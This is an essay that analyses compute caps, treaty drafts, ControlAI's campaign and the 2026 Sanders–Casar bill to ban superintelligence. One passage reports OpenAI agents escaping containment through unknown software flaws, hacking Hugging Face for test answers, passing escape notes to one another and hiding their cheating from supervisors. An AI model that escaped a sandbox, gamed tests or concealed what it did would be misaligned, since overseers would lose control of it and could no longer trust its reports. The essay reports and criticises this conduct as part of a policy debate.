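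A cap on training also does not cover the compute that developers use afterwards. They can let a finished model work through a problem at length before it answers, or run thousands of copies at once. OpenAI's o-series models, which began to appear in 2024, gain much of their ability from this extra reasoning. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) includes a limit on running models, starting at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Chips could help enforce it by requiring a new licence after a set amount of use. But such a rule affects everyday use of AI, whereas a cap on training affects only developers. Scher and colleagues see that as a reason to stop early, because once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments will have to control its use as well as the training of new ones.

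### *A Narrow Path* and the 2025 draft agreement

ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, goes beyond compute. Miotti wrote it in 2024 with Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport. In the first phase, countries would pass laws meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, they would create international institutions to stop those laws from collapsing because of rivalry or cheating. In the third, scientists would learn to measure intelligence properly and to build powerful AI that remains under human control.

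The first phase contains most of the prohibitions. Countries would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems and those that can escape the environment they run in. Developers would have to show that their models were bounded and predictable, and would need licences for models above a certain size. Independent national regulators could stop training runs, revoke licences, prosecute individuals and, in extreme cases, dissolve companies. Cloud providers would have to know who their customers were and be able to shut down those customers' work.

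In the online discussion of *A Narrow Path*, one commenter thought the ban on AIs improving AIs would be either too unpopular to enact or too weak to be useful. A reply from the authors' side said that the ban covered only "found systems", those produced by mathematical optimisation, and not ordinary software. The next reply pointed out that developers make nearly all useful modern AI, including ChatGPT, this way. The ban would therefore stop AI companies from using their chatbots to help write the code for the next ones. Another reader thought the plan's main weakness was that monitoring large data centres would not easily block better algorithms.

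Scher and colleagues at MIRI addressed that weakness in their November 2025 draft by restricting the research itself. They kept Miotti's ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP but would begin monitoring at 10²², ten times his Danger Threshold. Within the permitted range, inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods. Governments would also interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Scher and colleagues thought this manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They called restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but saw no other way to keep the cap effective.

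| Proposal | What it would ban | What it would supervise | When the limits could lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | Systems above 10²⁴ FLOP; AGI and superintelligence at any size | Systems from 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP | When an international agency has compelling evidence that it can build them safely |
| Hausenloy and colleagues, 2023 | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP outside MAGIC | Large runs below the ban | No date; MAGIC itself could advance as it proved its models safe |
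| *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI, 2024 | Superintelligence, AIs that improve AIs, AIs that can escape | Models large enough to need a licence | After at least 20 years, once the science exists to control such systems |
| Scher and colleagues, MIRI, 2025 | New training above 10²⁴ FLOP; research towards superintelligence | Training from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Possibly after years of success in alignment, with expert agreement and controls on misuse |

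Bans on particular abilities, as in *A Narrow Path*, still apply as algorithms become more efficient. But a regulator has to detect the ability first, which is the problem that compute limits were supposed to avoid. Compliance with the 2025 draft is easier to measure, and the draft restricts existing technology less. It would let people keep using models such as DeepSeek-R1 (trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP), which Miotti's treaty would outlaw.

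### Cheating, China and the costs of success

Some governments would presumably try to cheat. To make that harder, Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, they would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only 18 days to reach 10²². Small violations would therefore be fairly easy, but a serious one would require combining many hidden clusters. Governments would have to find chips already sold, using sales records, electricity consumption, inspections and spies. Voluntary registration would not be enough, since the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips. Inspectors would also need physical access, at least at first, because remote checks are immature.

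None of this prevents a country from breaking the rules openly. If one did, Scher and colleagues would begin with sanctions and then let countries use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. They do not specify these means but compare them with past interventions against weapons programmes, which have included sabotage and air strikes. This might work against a small state, but against a nuclear power it would risk the kind of war that the treaty's preamble treats as comparably dangerous to AI.

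China is the hardest case. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Miotti and Wasil propose using export controls and sanctions to bring in reluctant countries, but that leverage will weaken as China learns to make its own advanced chips. One critic of *A Narrow Path* also doubted that China would tolerate the independent regulators the plan depends on, and recalled that local officials in Hebei and Shandong had under-reported pollution until Beijing sent its own inspectors. The critic thought civil nuclear power was a better precedent, because international inspectors already work alongside Chinese state agencies in that industry.

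The 2025 draft is more realistic on this point. The United States and China would govern the agreement together through a council, and each could independently verify the other's compliance. As rivals, they would have good reason to check carefully. But both governments would first have to fear superintelligence more than they wanted it, and Scher and colleagues accepted that in 2025 neither was worried enough to agree.

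Governments that agreed to a halt would gain a great deal of power over everyone else. Scher and colleagues admitted that governments could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers. They replied that the alternative was worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it. They proposed limiting the danger through narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control. Their reply is strong if superintelligence is close but weaker if it is decades away, because the surveillance would start immediately. It also supports their plan better than it supports MAGIC, whose members would deliberately build the most powerful AI in one place. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted wide membership but suggested that few people should take part in the most advanced research, so most members would have to trust those few.

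The last objection is that a halt would sacrifice useful technology. Hausenloy and colleagues answered that specialised systems, such as those for medical imaging and fraud detection, would continue as before. That is true, but the cap would apply to general-purpose models, which many people now use every day. Scher and colleagues would keep existing models available and accept the loss of better ones, because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. That loss would grow with each year of the halt.

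Finke examined major treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that set specific conditions for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly deal with countries that want to leave early. Miotti's draft includes a condition for lifting the cap, but it also lets a country withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Finke would shorten the notice to four months, about as long as the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took to construct, so that members could respond if an outsider started to catch up. If the limits were set to expire on a fixed date, developers would spend the time until then preparing to scale up. Finke instead recommends a fixed initial period, with a new organisation set up at the start to decide what developers must show before the limits rise.

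## The campaign to ban superintelligence, 2025 to 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a short statement whose signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". They included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. They wanted the ban to last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers would proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support for the work. The 2023 letter had asked for a pause of at least six months, but the new statement set no date and left open who would judge whether either condition was met. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, later quoted both documents in a bill, *AI Data Center Moratorium*.

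### From AGI to superintelligence

Leahy's own position had shifted in the same direction. In October 2023, he and Gabriel Alfour wanted all AGI progress to stop. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, a 2026 essay for ControlAI, they asked governments to ban superintelligence worldwide, describing it as AI "powerful enough to outsmart, outdo and outcompete humans and humanity". Its precursors, which they define as everything critical to building it, including chips, techniques and the AI models people use today, would stay legal but be regulated and monitored under international supervision. They acknowledge that precursors are valuable, and mention AlphaFold, an AI system that has brought breakthroughs in biology, and the models that now do most software development tasks.

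A ban on superintelligence is easier to defend than a halt to AGI, because people would give up much less. But AGI would presumably count as a precursor to superintelligence. *The Compendium*, which Leahy and Alfour co-wrote, argued that AGI could take over AI research and soon produce superintelligence. If that is right, a government that allowed AGI would have very little time to intervene. The ban would then depend mostly on the supervision of precursors, which might need to be nearly as strict as a halt to AGI.

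Leahy had answered a reader's objections when Conjecture published its software roadmap for 2025 and beyond. The reader feared that he would spend years building AGI properly while somebody less careful got there first. They wanted him to help make ordinary language models follow instructions, and suggested that a coherent system might need to be only 51% aligned, since good people can have nasty thoughts without acting on them. Leahy replied that cognitive emulation was a plan for keeping AI below the level of AGI, not for building it. In 2023 Conjecture had presented it as a slower and safer route to AGI. He now called it a "grubby engineering compromise" and the least that would let science work. He wrote that with unlimited money and 200 years he would do something very different.

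The reader had also asked what chance of success the instruction-following approach would need to be a better bet than the slim chance of an enforceable pause. Leahy gave no odds for either, though he did not expect humanity to survive. He thought governance was essential because, without some way to restrain reckless developers, "all the technical alignment research in the world is irrelevant". He said he had inside information that made him think the politics could be solved, but that it would not fit in a comment, which left the reader's worry about Russia and China largely unanswered.

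In another essay, Leahy criticized people who propose building a "safe" superintelligence, such as an autonomous, godlike system that loves people. ControlAI's proposed ban makes no exception for such a system, so a developer could not avoid the ban by claiming that its superintelligence was friendly.

### Leahy moves to ControlAI

Leahy wrote in a March 2026 retrospective that his time with Conjecture was ending. He was joining ControlAI, which he had previously advised, as its US director. He had already done most of his governance work through ControlAI, and the move fit his view that technical work could not succeed without political restraint. It also weakened an old objection to his advocacy, which was that he ran an AI company that stood to gain from a pause in frontier AI development.

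The American campaign was under way before Leahy took charge. ControlAI says it has briefed members of Congress and their staff more than 100 times since mid-2025, and that it has helped constituents send over 195,000 messages to elected officials. The briefing count includes meetings with aides, so it is unclear how many legislators heard the argument in person. Both figures measure effort rather than whether anyone changed their mind. The campaign also extended to Canada, where Leahy gave evidence to a House of Commons committee and ControlAI campaigned with lawmakers in June 2026.

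By August Leahy had a new example, in which more than a thousand AI agents at OpenAI escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. In an interview summarised in Ashby's *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming* (2026), Leahy described how the agents used previously unknown software flaws to get out and left one another notes about how to escape. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that they tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions.

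The incident is better evidence for Leahy's argument than the analogies he used in 2023. He had predicted that AI systems trained to get the best score would behave like speedrunners, and these agents looked for a shortcut at other people's expense. Stealing test answers is far less serious than overthrowing humanity, and the escape alone cannot show that later systems would attempt the latter. But the agents did not need malice to cause harm, the part of his argument that Spencer Greenberg had questioned most.

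In the same interview, Leahy called superintelligence "an adversary" rather than a weapon or tool. He said it would destroy any country that built it, so it did not matter who did so first. Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly the opposite in September: "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

### Why ControlAI opposes a ban on data centres

Sanders had also proposed, with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, to stop companies building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed an AI safety law. Leahy and Alfour rejected the proposal, although it would have slowed the companies Leahy wanted to stop. They argued that companies would spend the money on better algorithms and run them in existing data centres. They cited an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, that training a model like GPT-2 may have cost $43,000 originally and costs about $73 now. That fall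 of nearly 600-fold reflects cheaper computing as well as better algorithms.

Companies could also build abroad, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba would be free to carry on. Leahy and Alfour therefore called an American ban on data centres "unilateral disarmament". They noted that armies already use AI precursors in war, and thought it unwise to give them up hoping that China would do the same. They would support restrictions through agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined. But they argued that a country should ban superintelligence even if no other country did, because a system that nobody can control also threatens the country that builds it.

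Their international regime would need strict inspections and escalating penalties. A country that built data centres above a certain size might face export controls, and one that automated too much of its economy or put general-purpose AI into its military command might face sanctions or trade embargoes. They also claimed a right of self-defence against countries that pursue superintelligence, which raises the same danger of war as MIRI's plan.

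Under a conditional agreement, no country has to take the risk of going first, but if each waits for the others, the restrictions may never begin. Leahy and Alfour also did not say how many countries would be enough. The United States and China would presumably both have to join, and neither government seemed worried enough in 2025 to do so.

Leahy and Alfour also complained in the essay that American companies had given strategic assets to opponents by releasing open-source software and publishing key techniques. This was a sharp change from Leahy's earlier work on open models at EleutherAI.

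### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their own superintelligence ban on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office cited the OpenAI escape, which the company took nearly two weeks to discover. It also quoted promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if they could not make their models safe, and complained that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to back up those promises. The bill sets a separate rule for each of three main categories.

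| Category | What it covers | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment | Permanent ban on building and deploying |
| Systems with a precursor trait | Systems with any one of six listed traits, such as the ability to automate AI research, deceive people or help design weapons of mass destruction | Ban on developing, possessing, funding or deploying, even inside a company |
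| Advanced AI | Systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations | Immediate pause, then federal charters for the companies that build or sell them |

The threshold for the pause, reported by Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, is ten times the cap in Andrea Miotti's draft treaty. The example cluster of 10,000 chips, performing 10¹⁸ operations per second in total, would need about 116 days to reach it. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. This gives the president a lot of control over the pause's length, because a president could prolong it for years by leaving posts empty or shorten it by rushing out weak rules.

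Developers would afterwards have to submit plans before beginning and get approval before releasing a system to the public. Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would require the department to monitor frontier models throughout their life cycles, oversee the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty". The government would also have to seek international agreements against superintelligence and support them with measures such as export controls.

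There is no sign that ControlAI helped write the bill. Sanders and Casar did not mention the organisation in their announcement or in the summary they released with it. ControlAI had spent more than a year asking Congress for this kind of legislation, which may have made such a bill more likely, but the October statement and the summer's incidents may have done so too.

The bill also only partly fits Leahy's published position. It includes the permanent ban and the search for international agreements that he and Alfour wanted. But its pause would begin immediately in the United States, whatever China did, and it would ban some precursors outright. Leahy and Alfour had warned months earlier that restricting AI development unilaterally would weaken the country economically and militarily. By that reasoning, the pause is open to the same objection as a moratorium on data centres. Casar acknowledged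 that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

In Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), the Associated Press gave the bill long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Trump opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised its sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

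By November Casar was promoting a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design and build better AI systems. He wrote "Ban RSI" on X, then said on a podcast that a "skinny bill" against it should be a priority in the new Congress and might win some Republican votes. The full bill will lapse unless the present Congress passes it before its term ends in early January 2027.

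### What counts as superintelligence

The definition of superintelligence changed during September. Sanders and Casar's first summary defined it as any system that could "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. Current models match or beat most people at programming, mathematics, translation and many written examinations. Leahy and Alfour had described Anthropic's Claude Mythos as superhuman at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. A court could reasonably have decided that models already on sale met this definition.

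The version unveiled on 23 September requires a system to exceed human performance, and to do so in most domains rather than a broad range of them. This is much closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence, and closer to the definition in another Senate bill, S. 2938, which according to Congress Docket includes "superhuman cognitive performance". But a regulator would still have to decide which humans to compare with. A model that beat the average adult at 80 of 100 tasks but the best specialist at only 15 would be superintelligent by the first comparison and far from it by the second. The choice of tasks matters too, since a list of office jobs would produce a different answer from one that included nursing and plumbing.

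Del Schlangen argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an opinion piece in the libertarian magazine Reason, that the bill's ban on precursors may cover current models even if the main definition does not. The first listed trait of a precursor is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models could automate research to build smarter AI and get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait. On that description, the bill would outlaw models that the leading laboratories already have.

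Schlangen also cited an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's contribution to the research. It is debatable whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating the research, but a system can also qualify by automating it. The objection is a persuasive reading of the text. The sponsors might not mind, since they want to stop frontier development now, but they would still have to explain what happens to people who use these models for other work. The ban covers possession, so it could apply to a university that runs one on its own computers. Casar said only that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs.

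A lawyer's essay, *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, criticizes bans defined by outcome. Some campaigners define AGI as anything AI companies build that could lead to human extinction. The lawyer objects that regulators must act before the harm occurs, and that nobody would be left to enforce a rule that depends on extinction. The essay recommends clear thresholds like those in nuclear treaties, which ban specific steps towards a weapon, and strict liability, under which a prosecutor does not have to prove intent or carelessness. Otherwise, the lawyer argues, companies would operate right up to a vague line, much as multinationals do with tax rules.

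One reader replied that campaigners did not need to put legal detail into a slogan. The American "assault weapons" ban had a simple name, but its text specified magazines holding more than ten rounds. The lawyer agreed that campaigns could focus on extinction, and objected only to giving the same general answer to a legislator who asked for specifics. Another reader said that perfect red lines were hard to find, so it was better to draw them too early than too late. This is sensible advice if extinction is a serious possibility, though drawing them early restricts more useful AI.

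ControlAI's description of superintelligence has some of the weakness the lawyer identified, because without tests that reveal the ability beforehand, nobody can tell that a system could outcompete humanity until it has done so. The part of the Sanders and Casar definition about disempowering humanity has the same problem. Their precursor list and compute threshold are the kind of earlier, more concrete limits the lawyer wanted, but they also bring today's models within reach of the ban. On penalties, Schlangen objected that people could be convicted for recklessness without intending to break the law, while the lawyer would not require prosecutors to prove even recklessness.

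### Slowing down instead

Roll Call reported that by September 2026 people in industry and government were calling for a pause in developing the most advanced AI. According to Fortune, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk wanted more government oversight, which put them at odds with Trump.

Casar opposed leaving the decision to the companies, saying that voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk were "not how this works in any other industry". Leahy's colleagues had made a similar argument before the Bletchley summit. But a temporary pause or closer oversight could still eventually allow someone to build superintelligence lawfully, which Leahy wants to rule out.

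Paul Christiano, whose support for responsible scaling policies Leahy had attacked in 2023, proposed a pause of his own in a November interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. Christiano saw a one in three chance that, without any slowing, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would arrive within a year. He wanted laboratories to pause further algorithmic progress until they could protect their model weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he said, China might steal a system halfway through a period of very rapid improvement, and American developers would feel unable to slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

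This position is closer to Leahy's than the one Christiano held three years earlier. It addresses algorithms, which a compute cap misses, and Leahy and Alfour had also criticised the laboratories' poor security. But Christiano's pause would last only until the secrets were safe. He thought no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and hoped AI systems would work out a solution as they improved. *The Compendium*, which Leahy co-wrote, had expressed doubt that people could check such work. Better security would not change Leahy's position either, because he expects superintelligence to destroy whoever has it, whether they developed it or stole it.
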